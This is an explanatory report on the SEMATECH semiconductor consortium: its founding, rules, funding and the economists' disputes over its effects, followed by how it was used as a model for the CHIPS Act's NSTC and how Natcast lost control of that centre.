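# SEMATECH as a model for government-backed AI research and safety consortia

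## What was SEMATECH, and how did it work?

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was a nonprofit research consortium that competing American chipmakers set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. The companies governed it jointly and shared the funding. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid close to half of it until 1996. The consortium was based in Austin, Texas, later moved to Albany, New York, and ended in 2015. US chipmakers regained market share during its first decade. Economists dispute how much of that recovery SEMATECH caused, but policymakers have treated it as a template ever since, at first for fields such as high-definition television and lately for artificial intelligence.

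### Chips and the machines that make them

Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that holds hundreds of copies of the same circuit. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a machine called a stepper projects the circuit pattern onto it through a glass mask, a few copies at a time. Gases or chemicals etch the pattern into the surface, and a beam of atoms then changes how well the exposed silicon conducts. Manufacturers repeat this cycle up to 20 times, aligning each layer with the last, then add metal contacts, test the circuits and slice the wafer into chips. Because defects show up only near the end, the cost of a chip depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the first annual review for the consortium's federal advisory council, put early yields on complex chips as low as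 10 or 15 per cent and mature yields at 80 per cent or more.

Chipmakers buy most of these machines from equipment suppliers. About 500 suppliers operated in the United States in the late 1980s. By Mayer's account, only a handful had annual sales above $50 million, and most sold less than $10 million. US chipmakers did not work closely with them, partly to protect their own circuit designs, so suppliers got little systematic feedback on how their machines performed in a working factory. Many Japanese suppliers belonged to large electronics groups that bought and tested the machines in house.

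If a chipmaker pays to help a supplier fix a faulty stepper, its rivals can buy the better stepper too. Economists call this a spillover, meaning a benefit that other firms get from one firm's research without paying for that research. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, express it as a coefficient β between 0 and 1. If firm 1 spends H₁ on research and firm 2 spends H₂, firm 1 can draw on H₁ + βH₂, which ranges from its own research alone (β = 0) to all of both firms' research (β = 1). When β is high, each firm is tempted to let the others pay for the research.

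Precompetitive research is research that rivals are willing to share because they compete on what they build with it. For SEMATECH, this meant general knowledge of how to make chips, never the design of a particular chip. Mayer thought it was important to choose work far enough from any product that competitors would cooperate, but close enough to produce results within a commercially useful time.

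### Why the chipmakers joined forces

By Mayer's figures, the world market share of US firms that made chips for sale fell from 57 to 43 per cent between 1981 and 1986, with most of the lost share going to Japan. Their weak point was manufacturing. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese plants produced wafers two to three times as fast as American plants with the same equipment.

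Japan had tried joint research before SEMATECH. In the mid-1970s, its government set up the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project to improve the manufacture of chips for mainframe computers, according to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998). Observers in Japan and the United States later credited the project, together with parallel projects at the state telephone company, with helping Japanese firms catch up.

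Moore said fear of antitrust law had kept American firms from talking usefully about their work, except at certain conferences. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk but did not remove it. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH* says Congress passed the act with the VLSI Project in mind. Courts now had to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and could not treat it as illegal in itself. If a venture registered with the government, plaintiffs could recover their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The act covered only research until Congress extended it to joint production in 1993.

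The rest of the push for SEMATECH came from the Pentagon. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared American and Japanese companies in 25 chip products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the rest were about even, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The board reported in February 1987 that US weapons relied on superior electronics and that the country was losing the industry that produced those electronics. The military bought only a small fraction of American chips, so its orders alone could not keep that industry competitive.

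The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, set up a planning group in September 1986. The companies incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987, Congress authorised federal money that December, and the consortium chose Austin as its site in January 1988. Accounts differ on whether it had 13 or 14 founders, probably because it had 13 charter members in 1987 and 14 members in 1988, by Flamm and Wang's count. GAO and most others list the 14.

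### The rules

SEMATECH admitted only US-owned firms. Its 14 members were AT&T, Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) put their share of US chipmaking capacity at about 80 per cent. In 1988 the consortium rejected Japanese-owned applicants with American operations, including Hitachi's US subsidiary (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996) and NEC (Flamm and Wang). But members could still form joint ventures with foreign companies, and at least five already had arrangements with Japanese firms.

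Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales every year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large firms. A company with sales of $20 million would have owed 5 per cent of them, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 per cent. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. SEMATECH replied, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), that each company had one vote on the board whatever it paid, and that the maximum kept the largest members from dominating. Firms that joined late also owed dues for every year since the founding, a rule meant to stop them from waiting until the consortium had succeeded. Few US firms joined after the start, which Moore counted among SEMATECH's disappointments.

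The participation agreement committed members to full funding for the first four years and required them to give two years' notice before withdrawing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, provided up to $100 million a year in matching funds, in proportion to what the members contributed. Federal, state and local money together could not exceed half the cost of the research, and an outside accountant had to certify the members' payments before DARPA released its share. By the end of 1991 the companies had contributed $393 million and DARPA $370 million. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who moderated the session at which Moore spoke, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose presence made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

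Congress wanted industry to lead and limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme. Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH*, signed in May 1988, the consortium drew up its yearly plan "in consultation with" the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon could use the results for its own needs but could not pass them on for commercial use. The money came as a grant, free of the usual procurement rules, and DARPA's representative sat on the board without a vote. DARPA still had some leverage, mostly before the first payment. It would not sign until SEMATECH promised a more detailed plan and agreed to spend at least 20 per cent of the budget on outside research.

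SEMATECH's charter barred it from selling chips. Its by-laws also barred members from discussing their product plans, marketing and prices, the subjects most likely to bring an antitrust case. Members could research whatever they liked outside the consortium.

### How rivals learned to share

About 220 of SEMATECH's roughly 400 technical staff in Austin were assignees, employees whom member firms lent for six to 30 months, typically two years. Knowledge reached the member firms mainly through these assignees. SEMATECH agreed not to hire an assignee permanently without the employer's consent, so that firms would not be afraid to send good people.

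SEMATECH's member companies took time to trust one another. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, a former chairman of SEMATECH, recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." He said the mood changed when the companies discovered they had been working separately on the same problems. Members also told GAO that in many cases they found they had been guarding similar trade secrets.

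Spencer thought people mattered more than any other part of the design, including stable funding and university ties. Companies had to send their best engineers and then reward them with a promotion, a bonus or other recognition when they returned. Companies that didn't reward them tended to lose them to competitors. Thirteen of the 19 returned assignees GAO interviewed said the posting had been valuable or very valuable for their careers.

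### Keeping results from non-members

Two early rules gave paying members first access to SEMATECH's work. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year. SEMATECH also licensed its own inventions only to members for two years, after which other US firms could license them for a nominal royalty.

The equipment rule hurt the suppliers it was supposed to help. They were losing ground to Japanese competitors and needed every customer they could find, but the rule kept them out of most of the world market for a new product's first year. Suppliers and non-members both criticized it. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced it with a right for members to order first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months, and also dropped the two-year licence. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including Japanese chipmakers. The president of VLSI Research, a market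 research firm, warned GAO that companies outside the consortium might now get much the same benefits as its members without paying dues.

### From a model factory to the equipment suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget in house, mostly on a production line in Austin. Members would work there together to learn to make circuits with ever finer lines, first 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a millionth of a metre), then 0.5, then 0.35. AT&T and IBM each contributed a memory chip and engineering help to get the production line running.

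In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers would not survive without a major effort, and it shifted its spending towards them. Irwin and Klenow report that spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, or about 56 per cent of that year's $233 million budget. GAO gives a similar but slightly lower share for 1991, with 48 per cent of the budget going to all outside research. By September 1992 the Austin factory was using only about 60 per cent of its capacity.

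Much of the new work was testing machines and agreeing on what to ask suppliers for. SEMATECH bought 14 steppers from the supplier GCA and placed them with four members, whose engineers ran them on production lines and reported the results. Another supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because each chipmaker wanted its own modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, made the top ten standard and cut nine months from the schedule.

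The threat to suppliers explains the timing of the change, but Ham and colleagues say the main reason was that members did not want to show one another the manufacturing processes that decided who won in the market. This fits Moore's recollection that some companies had joined to receive next-generation technology and others for joint research on manufacturing, and that the first production lines achieved little. The two explanations are compatible, because a more reliable stepper was useful to every member and revealed nobody's process. Equipment was therefore the research these rivals could most easily agree to share. The suppliers also had secrets to protect, so most projects moved to their sites and they generally kept the intellectual property.

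SEMATECH lost three members over its new direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992 and Harris followed a year later, leaving 11 members. All three complained that the consortium had abandoned its original aim of developing better chipmaking processes and now gave cash grants to equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected when they joined.

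### After the federal money

Congress planned to fund SEMATECH for five years, then extended its support. By Moore's figure, the government spent about $850 million in all. In 1994 the board decided not to ask for more, which Moore recalled surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own." The decision was probably less bold than it looked, because DARPA had told GAO in 1992 that it planned to phase out money reserved for SEMATECH, and Irwin and Klenow cite reports of a 1987 understanding that funding would stop after ten years.

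Sources disagree about the last year of the subsidy. Irwin and Klenow, writing in 1995, expected it to run into fiscal 1997. Flamm and Wang say it ended in fiscal 1996, and the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy 1980-2025* (2025) gives that year as the board's cut-off. The later accounts are safer to rely on because they were written after the subsidy ended.

By then SEMATECH was also relaxing its ban on foreign members. The industry wanted to move to wafers 300 millimetres across, and the new tools looked likely to cost more than $10 billion to develop, about ten times as much as the previous generation. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and spent more than they gained from being first. In late 1995 SEMATECH therefore set up a subsidiary, the International 300mm Initiative, with six American chipmakers, three European, three South Korean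 and one from Taiwan. Japan's leading firms formed their own consortium. More joint projects with foreign companies followed, and in 1999 the whole organisation became International SEMATECH.

In 2007 the consortium moved its headquarters to Albany after New York State provided funding, so it again relied partly on public money. Its activity declined over the following years, and in 2015 SUNY Polytechnic, part of New York's state university system, absorbed it.

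## Did SEMATECH work?

SEMATECH's technical results, its benefits to members, and its return to taxpayers have to be judged separately, because success in one didn't guarantee success in another. The evidence on its technical work is fairly good. Most of the evidence on what members gained comes from the members themselves, and nobody seems to have measured what the public got for its money.

### Technical goals

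SEMATECH aimed to return American chipmakers to world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. In September of that year, GAO concluded that they would only match Japan, and only in the capability of their equipment. Japanese plants still made chips more cheaply because their yields were higher. GAO thought the consortium had promised more than it could deliver in five years on $200 million a year.

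SEMATECH reached its first target, lines 0.8 microns wide, in 1989. American companies outside the consortium had been selling chips with lines that narrow since 1986, as Brink Lindsey pointed out in Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992). Lindsey, a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters, wanted Congress to end the subsidy. SEMATECH also reached 0.5 microns after Japanese companies and IBM had, but its spokesman told the American Institute of Physics that nobody had done it before using only American equipment. That mattered because SEMATECH was by then trying to save American suppliers.

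Those suppliers did start to recover. Their share of the world market had fallen from 69 per cent in 1983 to 45 per cent in 1990, by Lindsey's figures. The five largest gained share in 1991, according to the trade news site Tech Monitor. Motorola said that 80 per cent of the equipment in its Austin plant was American. Of 26 supplier executives GAO interviewed, 23 said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. Lindsey accepted that the consortium's work with suppliers had been useful, but argued that chipmakers spent several billion dollars a year on equipment and materials and could have kept American suppliers in business with their own orders.

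GAO's overall verdict was favourable: SEMATECH had shown that a government-industry consortium could help improve an industry's technological position. In the same report, GAO said it was uncertain whether this could be repeated elsewhere, or under what conditions. GAO relied largely on interviews and progress reviews, which are a reasonable guide to whether projects finished on time but can't show how the industry would have done without SEMATECH.

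### The failure of GCA

SEMATECH's best-known failure was GCA, the Massachusetts stepper maker. The conglomerate General Signal rescued GCA from its debts in 1988, paying $70 million to $80 million. Tech Monitor reported that the purchase would create the world's largest stepper maker. SEMATECH then bought 14 GCA steppers for about $2 million each. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the think tank CSIS, puts SEMATECH's total investment in GCA at $75 million.

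SEMATECH's money helped GCA modernise, but too few chipmakers bought its machines. GCA lost about $7 million in the first nine months of 1992. Its owner, General Signal, decided to sell it despite expecting to take a $58.2 million charge, Tech Monitor reported, and GCA closed its factory in 1993. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure and concludes that a supply chain of purely domestic firms was out of reach. A simpler lesson is that SEMATECH could not make its members buy the machines it had paid to improve.

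### What members gained

Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while it contributed about $17 million a year. Irwin and Klenow take these figures from a 1992 article in the trade press. If the savings built up over the consortium's first four or five years, Intel got back roughly three times what it put in. But Intel made this estimate itself, and as a founding member it had an interest in keeping the subsidy.

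Members saved money in some ordinary ways. In what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking, members anonymously pooled about 50 measures of factory performance, so that each could recognise only its own numbers. According to CSIS, one company found that it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the data to get a lower rate. SEMATECH also learned to test a new machine in isolation, using computer models to simulate the rest of the production line. This was as accurate as running a full line and 25 per cent faster.

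Members also got equipment. Lindsey reports that Intel received a free $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it, together worth 23 per cent of its yearly dues. T. J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress Semiconductor, called such deals kickbacks. That label is probably too harsh, since members did testing work in return, but the deals made the companies' net contribution smaller than their dues.

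Albert Link, David Teece and Finan tried to measure the gains more systematically. They surveyed member companies about a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993 and used the answers to calculate a private rate of return, meaning the return to members. They did not estimate the benefit to anyone else. Flamm and Wang explain that the members had never consistently tracked their gains, so their answers were partly guesses. Where a company would not guess, the researchers entered zero, so they thought their results were probably too low.

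In a 1996 dissertation, John Horrigan used share prices instead of the companies' own estimates, studying how the stock market reacted when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and built computers or other systems from them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Members that only made chips, such as Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, gained little. He also found some evidence that non-members benefited. Investors may have expected competition to pass the gains on to chip users.

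The best evidence that membership was worth the money is that companies kept paying for it. According to Flamm and Wang, members contributed more to SEMATECH after the federal subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. This evidence covers only the companies that stayed, and three had already left.

### More research, or cheaper research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two ways SEMATECH could have helped its members. Their commitment hypothesis is that it bound companies to pay for research with high spillovers, which each would otherwise have left to its rivals, so members should spend more on research in total. Their sharing hypothesis is that members stopped duplicating one another's work, so they should spend less. They thought only commitment could justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research already have a strong incentive to set up a consortium themselves.

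Their model starts from effective R&D, the research a company can draw on. For member *i* it is:

REᵢ = RIᵢ + (1 + λ)θᵢRS

RIᵢ is the company's own research spending, and RS is the total that all members pay to the consortium. λ is the public matching rate, which is 1 if the government adds a dollar for every dollar from members. θᵢ is the value to the company of a dollar of consortium research, compared with a dollar of its own research.

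Suppose 14 identical members each pay dues of 1 per cent of sales, and the federal government matches the full amount. The consortium then spends 28 per cent of one member's sales, and its work is worth 28θ per cent of sales to each member. If that work is a perfect substitute for a member's own research, the member still wants the same amount of effective R&D, so it cuts its own spending by 28θ per cent of sales. Including the 1 per cent it pays in dues, its total research spending falls by (28θ − 1) per cent of sales.

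If θ is 0.09, meaning that a dollar of consortium research is worth nine cents to each member, the fall is 28 × 0.09 − 1, or about 1.5 per cent of sales. Such a small value is enough because each member gets the results of 28 dollars of research for every dollar it pays. If θ were below about 0.036, the dues would cost more than they saved. If it were above 0.36, members would have stopped doing their own research, which they clearly hadn't.

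By the same calculation, with θ at 0.09 and no matching federal subsidy, 14 members would still save about 0.26 per cent of sales, while 11 would roughly break even. Eleven members remained as the subsidy neared its end, and they kept paying. Either the consortium's research had become more useful to them by then, or they valued something the model leaves out.

To test the two hypotheses, Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was classified as semiconductors, from 1970 to 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members qualified: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After allowing for each company's usual spending, its age, its research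 the year before and conditions in the industry that year, Irwin and Klenow found that membership lowered research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales.

Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 per cent of sales as a rough middle figure for the cut in members' research spending. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the cut came to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of all research spending in the sample. Under the commitment hypothesis, spending could have risen by up to 1 per cent of sales. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted the results better. They had also asked all 14 current and former members about SEMATECH's effect on their research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference and two said it had let them spend less.

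Irwin and Klenow's other results were weaker. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to non-members, far more than savings on research could explain, and the effect shrank when they measured profits against assets. They found no clear effect on investment or productivity. Klenow nevertheless said in Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it." The published paper is more careful and describes the results as a small step towards estimating the return to society.

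### Flamm and Wang's reply

Flamm and Wang reexamined the same data in 2003 and found problems with the sample. Ten of the 71 companies designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 12 others were not directly involved in chip production. Another 11 made only simple components such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members belonged to a group of just 11 broad-based chip manufacturers, so Irwin and Klenow had mostly compared them with companies in different businesses.

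Flamm and Wang also found errors in Irwin and Klenow's printed results. The columns for research relative to sales and research relative to assets were swapped, and Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the other figures. The most important discrepancy was in the estimate that counts every company equally. Irwin and Klenow printed −1.04, but Flamm and Wang got −0.01, which is practically zero. The estimate that gives more weight to companies with more assets was still −1.53.

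Flamm and Wang then removed the companies that did not belong, added new ones and extended the data to 1998. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on research spending, as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Data | Companies count equally | Larger companies count for more |
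|---|---|---|
| 1996 study, as printed | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| Same data, run again | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Integrated-circuit companies only, to 1993 | 0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
| More integrated-circuit companies, to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The weighted estimates are consistently negative, but the unweighted ones vary widely. Flamm and Wang also used a method that corrects for a known bias in this kind of model, which gave smaller effects with wide margins of error. When they let the effect vary over time, 1998 stood out, with members spending much less than other companies. They speculated that members could spend less that year because SEMATECH had already sped up their technological progress, while other companies had to spend heavily to catch up. For equipment suppliers that worked with SEMATECH, most estimates were positive but too imprecise to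 support a conclusion.

They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that the model did not fit the industry well. At the National Research Council symposium, Flamm put the difference at about zero. The $300 million figure is therefore much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. These two papers still appear to be the main econometric work on the question.

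Flamm and Wang's other objection, which would apply even if the figure were right, is that research spending can fall while effective R&D stays the same or rises. If a consortium runs a one-dollar experiment once for 14 companies that would each have run it themselves, they spend 13 dollars less in total and learn just as much. Spending can also fall under commitment, because companies that coordinate their research to maximise joint profits will spend less if spillovers are small.

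Sharing research can even raise spending. Suppose each of two companies needs $60 million of preliminary research before it can spend $50 million developing a product worth $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a case that Flamm and Wang describe, in which consortium research complements a company's own research instead of replacing it. Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that their prediction depended on consortium research and company research being substitutes.

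The same example shows why the government might subsidize sharing. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an inventor usually can't charge every user the full value of an invention, so research can be worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, even if no rival copies anything. Companies may then do too little research however well they share it. But Flamm and Wang add that companies racing for a patent may do too much. Whether a subsidy makes sense therefore depends on the case and can't be determined from total research spending alone.

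### Other reasons for the recovery

American chipmakers began to recover around the time SEMATECH started, but other things changed too. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. Japan signed a trade agreement in July 1986 that set minimum prices for its chip exports and aimed to give foreign companies 20 per cent of its home market. Demand also shifted from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, towards microprocessors and other logic chips. Irwin and Klenow thought these three changes might explain most of the turnaround.

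Lindsey put most weight on the shift to logic chips. American companies had 48 per cent of the market for complex logic chips and Japanese companies 43 per cent, while in high-volume memory chips the Japanese led by 62 per cent to 23 per cent. Customers chose logic chips mainly for their design, so small companies could do well without the best factories. Many of the most profitable newcomers, such as Xilinx and Altera, had no factories and paid others to make their chips. SEMATECH's work on manufacturing could have done little for their designs. The main exception among the established companies was Intel, a SEMATECH member that dominated microprocessors.

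The timing also weakens the case for SEMATECH, because the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had only just moved to Austin. The case is stronger for equipment, where SEMATECH had put most of its effort. Moore said American suppliers began to regain market share when SEMATECH was starting to "get traction." But the weaker dollar also helped suppliers, so the size of SEMATECH's contribution is still a guess.

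### The objections of smaller companies

Rodgers argued that SEMATECH helped large American companies at the expense of small ones. When his engineers visited Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing machines, in 1989, they were not allowed to see a machine in a back room. A year later, as an expert witness in a tax case, he gained access to SEMATECH's contracts and learned that the machine fell under the one-year ban on sales to non-members. SEMATECH defended the ban by arguing that its members had paid for the technology.

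Rodgers also thought the original model factory could never have worked. Chipmakers cut their costs by making and selling large volumes, and the usual estimate was that costs fell by about 30 per cent each time total output doubled. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so it could only imitate this process. It turned away from the factory early on, which suggests he was right.

His complaint about unfair competition is harder to judge. Executives of ten non-member chipmakers told GAO that they had generally received slight benefits at most, yet five thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's competitive position at least moderately. Horrigan's share-price data also suggest that outsiders gained a little. If early access to equipment did hurt non-members, some of the members' gains came at the expense of other American companies. Irwin and Klenow's method could not detect this because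 it only compared members with non-members.

### Whether the public got its money's worth

Moore thought the government had made a very good investment, since Intel alone later paid more tax every quarter than the whole federal contribution. Intel's taxes count as a return on that investment only if Intel owed its success to SEMATECH, and Moore himself said the industry's recovery had many causes. Scientific American's *Semiconductor Subsidies* (1996) asked whether the government could have reached the same goal for much less money.

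The benefits to the American economy were also hard to trace. Several members were building advanced factories in Europe and Asia, and IBM, Texas Instruments and others were developing chips with Japanese partners. GAO thought SEMATECH might support jobs at American equipment suppliers, a $10 billion industry, but found the effect on the $60 billion chip industry harder to assess. It warned that SEMATECH's success might not create many more American jobs.

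A subsidy is easiest to justify for research that companies would not pay for themselves, and much of SEMATECH's work does not seem to fit that description. About 80 per cent of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. The economist Linda Cohen argued in 1994 that subsidised joint ventures tend to favour research whose benefits companies can keep. But better equipment eventually reached non-members and foreign chipmakers too, so SEMATECH's members could not have kept all the benefits of that work.

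To determine whether SEMATECH worked, economists would need to estimate what it was worth to chip buyers and to companies both inside and outside it, compared with a world in which it never existed. Irwin and Klenow said in 1996 that this work still had to be done. The members' decision to continue without federal money shows that they valued the consortium, but it also raises the possibility that they would have paid for it themselves from the start in 1987. McFadden thought they would not have, but there is no way to test this.

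## Who has proposed to copy SEMATECH, for chips and for AI?

The closest copy of SEMATECH has been the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a chip research consortium that Congress authorised in January 2021 and funded the next year. The nonprofit that ran it lasted about two years before the government cut off its funding. Few writers seem to have proposed an AI version, and those who have describe it only briefly.

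### A new consortium for chips

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion for factories and about $11 billion for research. Congress told the Commerce Department to set up the main research programme, the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), as a public-private consortium that would develop and prototype advanced chips and train workers. The chipmakers' trade body, SIA (2024), put the NSTC's budget at $5 billion, while SEMATECH had spent about $200 million a year.

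CSIS called the NSTC the part of the act that most closely resembled SEMATECH. SEMATECH had planned its research in workshops where companies agreed which technologies they would need and by when. CSIS recommended similar roadmaps, and it wanted the NSTC to bring chipmakers and their suppliers together, as SEMATECH had. It also favoured working with companies in allied countries, because SEMATECH had failed to build a purely American supply chain.

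Much of the other advice was about flexibility. SEMATECH's managers could drop plans that no longer made sense because the government had not fixed the consortium's technical targets years ahead. They scrapped a plan to build new clean rooms for each generation of chips and cut the planned workforce from 750 to 650 to free money for research. When they turned towards equipment suppliers, DARPA had some doubts but did not stop them. CSIS thought a contract with fixed long-term goals would very likely have broken up the consortium.

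CSIS also wanted the NSTC to borrow engineers from its members, with some safeguards. Few of SEMATECH's assignees had experience managing budgets, and some promoted pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with the research plan. SEMATECH had to create an investment council to control how managers awarded contracts.

These lessons rest partly on the views of William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, and on a history by Larry Browning and Judy Shetler. Both are useful for understanding how the consortium worked from day to day, but they can't show that flexible grants or borrowed engineers caused the industry's recovery.

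### Who should choose the research?

SIA wanted the research programme to be "driven by the priorities of the U.S. semiconductor industry." The Institute for Progress think tank's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), by Arrian Ebrahimi and Jordan Schneider, argued instead that the NSTC should choose its own long-term projects, even if established companies disliked them at first. Ebrahimi and Schneider feared that it would otherwise become a subsidy for low-risk research that companies already planned to do.

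IFP gave examples of work that no company had enough reason to do alone. Chipmakers hesitate to try new materials such as silicon carbide, which might contaminate their production lines, so start-ups struggle to prove that those materials work. In AI, companies were competing to improve the kind of chip that suits today's models. IFP wanted the NSTC to pursue riskier designs, such as chips that compute with light, because they might suit other kinds of AI. It also wanted a joint search for security flaws in chips assembled from several companies' parts, since no single company can see all the weak points.

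IFP based its proposed structure for the NSTC more on Imec, a Belgian chip research centre founded in 1984, than on SEMATECH. The Flemish government supplied more than half of Imec's money for its first ten years, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, and by 2024 industry supplied 75 per cent. IFP proposed a similar path for the NSTC: public money would build a central campus in the first five years, and fees for joint projects would cover more of the cost in the next five. The NSTC would not do much paid work for individual companies until after that. Members would get free licences to its inventions for the first decade, with narrower sharing later. SEMATECH, by contrast, kept its results for members at first and later opened them up.

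SEMATECH's history partly supports both sides. Its members chose the research and kept paying after the federal money ended, but they mostly chose projects that would produce results within three years. An independent NSTC could have taken on harder problems, but it would then have had to persuade companies to pay for research they had not asked for.

By early 2025, Ebrahimi and a new co-author, Brady Helwig, thought the NSTC had become too slow and too dependent on consensus. Writing for rebuilding.tech, they proposed hiring programme managers for limited periods, as DARPA does, and letting them choose projects without industry's approval. They also asked Congress for another five years of funding after 2027. They argued against starting again because it would waste time.

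### How Natcast lost the NSTC

In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that a new, independent nonprofit would run the NSTC, rather than the department itself. It then picked a committee to select the board of the nonprofit, which became Natcast. On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president, the department signed an agreement that made Natcast the NSTC's operator for ten years and promised it up to $7.4 billion. The agreement also covered a facility for advanced packaging (assembling chips into larger units), which may explain why the sum was higher than SIA's $5 billion.

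On 25 August 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (2025), told Natcast that the agreement was void. He cited the Government Corporation Control Act, which allows an agency to create a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. Congress had told the department to establish the NSTC but had not authorised a corporation to operate it.

Lutnick argued that the department had created Natcast, citing a 250-page guidebook that officials had written for the founding trustees. It explained how to choose a name and a state of incorporation and included draft by-laws, which Natcast adopted almost word for word. Natcast took its original name, SemiUS, from the department's top three suggestions.

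Lutnick also objected that the agreement required yearly payments and left out the usual clause allowing the government to end a contract at its convenience. In a Department of Commerce press release, he called Natcast a "slush fund" that enriched Biden loyalists. The release listed the earlier government posts of Natcast's leaders but gave no example of misspent money.

Natcast's supporters answered some of these objections. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, interviewed five anonymous sources who had served on its board or overseen it from federal agencies. One said that independence would have protected long-term research from yearly changes in government funding. A former board member said the department had, if anything, too much control, because it could veto any of Natcast's programmes. The Justice Department had also told the Biden administration informally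 that the plan seemed lawful. In 2025 its lawyers acknowledged that advice but said its reasoning was flawed.

The veto weakens Lutnick's claim that Natcast was unaccountable. But it also makes Natcast look more like an arm of the Commerce Department, which strengthens his legal case. The Justice Department's opinion came from the government's own lawyers, so it carries less weight than a court ruling would.

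SEMATECH avoided this legal problem because companies founded it before Congress authorised money for it by name. For Natcast, Congress acted first, and the Commerce Department then arranged for someone to create the organisation.

SEMATECH also had money from its members, who paid about half its costs, so it could continue after the federal subsidy ended in 1996. Almost all of Natcast's funding was federal, and by November 2025 it had laid off most of its staff. The comparison is a little unfair to Natcast, since it was only two years old and Imec had also begun entirely on public money. Still, a consortium that depends on one government agency can disappear if that agency withdraws its support.

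### Equity stakes in place of a consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, took over the NSTC. It invited companies and researchers to propose projects of at least $10 million and said it would act more like a venture capital investor. NIST strongly recommended that applicants suggest how taxpayers could earn a financial return. The government cancelled funding for Natcast's three planned research centres. One was in Albany, SEMATECH's last home, where Natcast and the department had planned to spend up to $825 million on access to advanced machines for printing circuits.

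In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million to build optical connections alongside AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for ways to stack and connect chips. The other four companies would get smaller amounts, including $34 million for OBSIDIA to detect counterfeit or malicious components. The government would take a minority stake in each company. The department still had to review and approve the awards before they became final.

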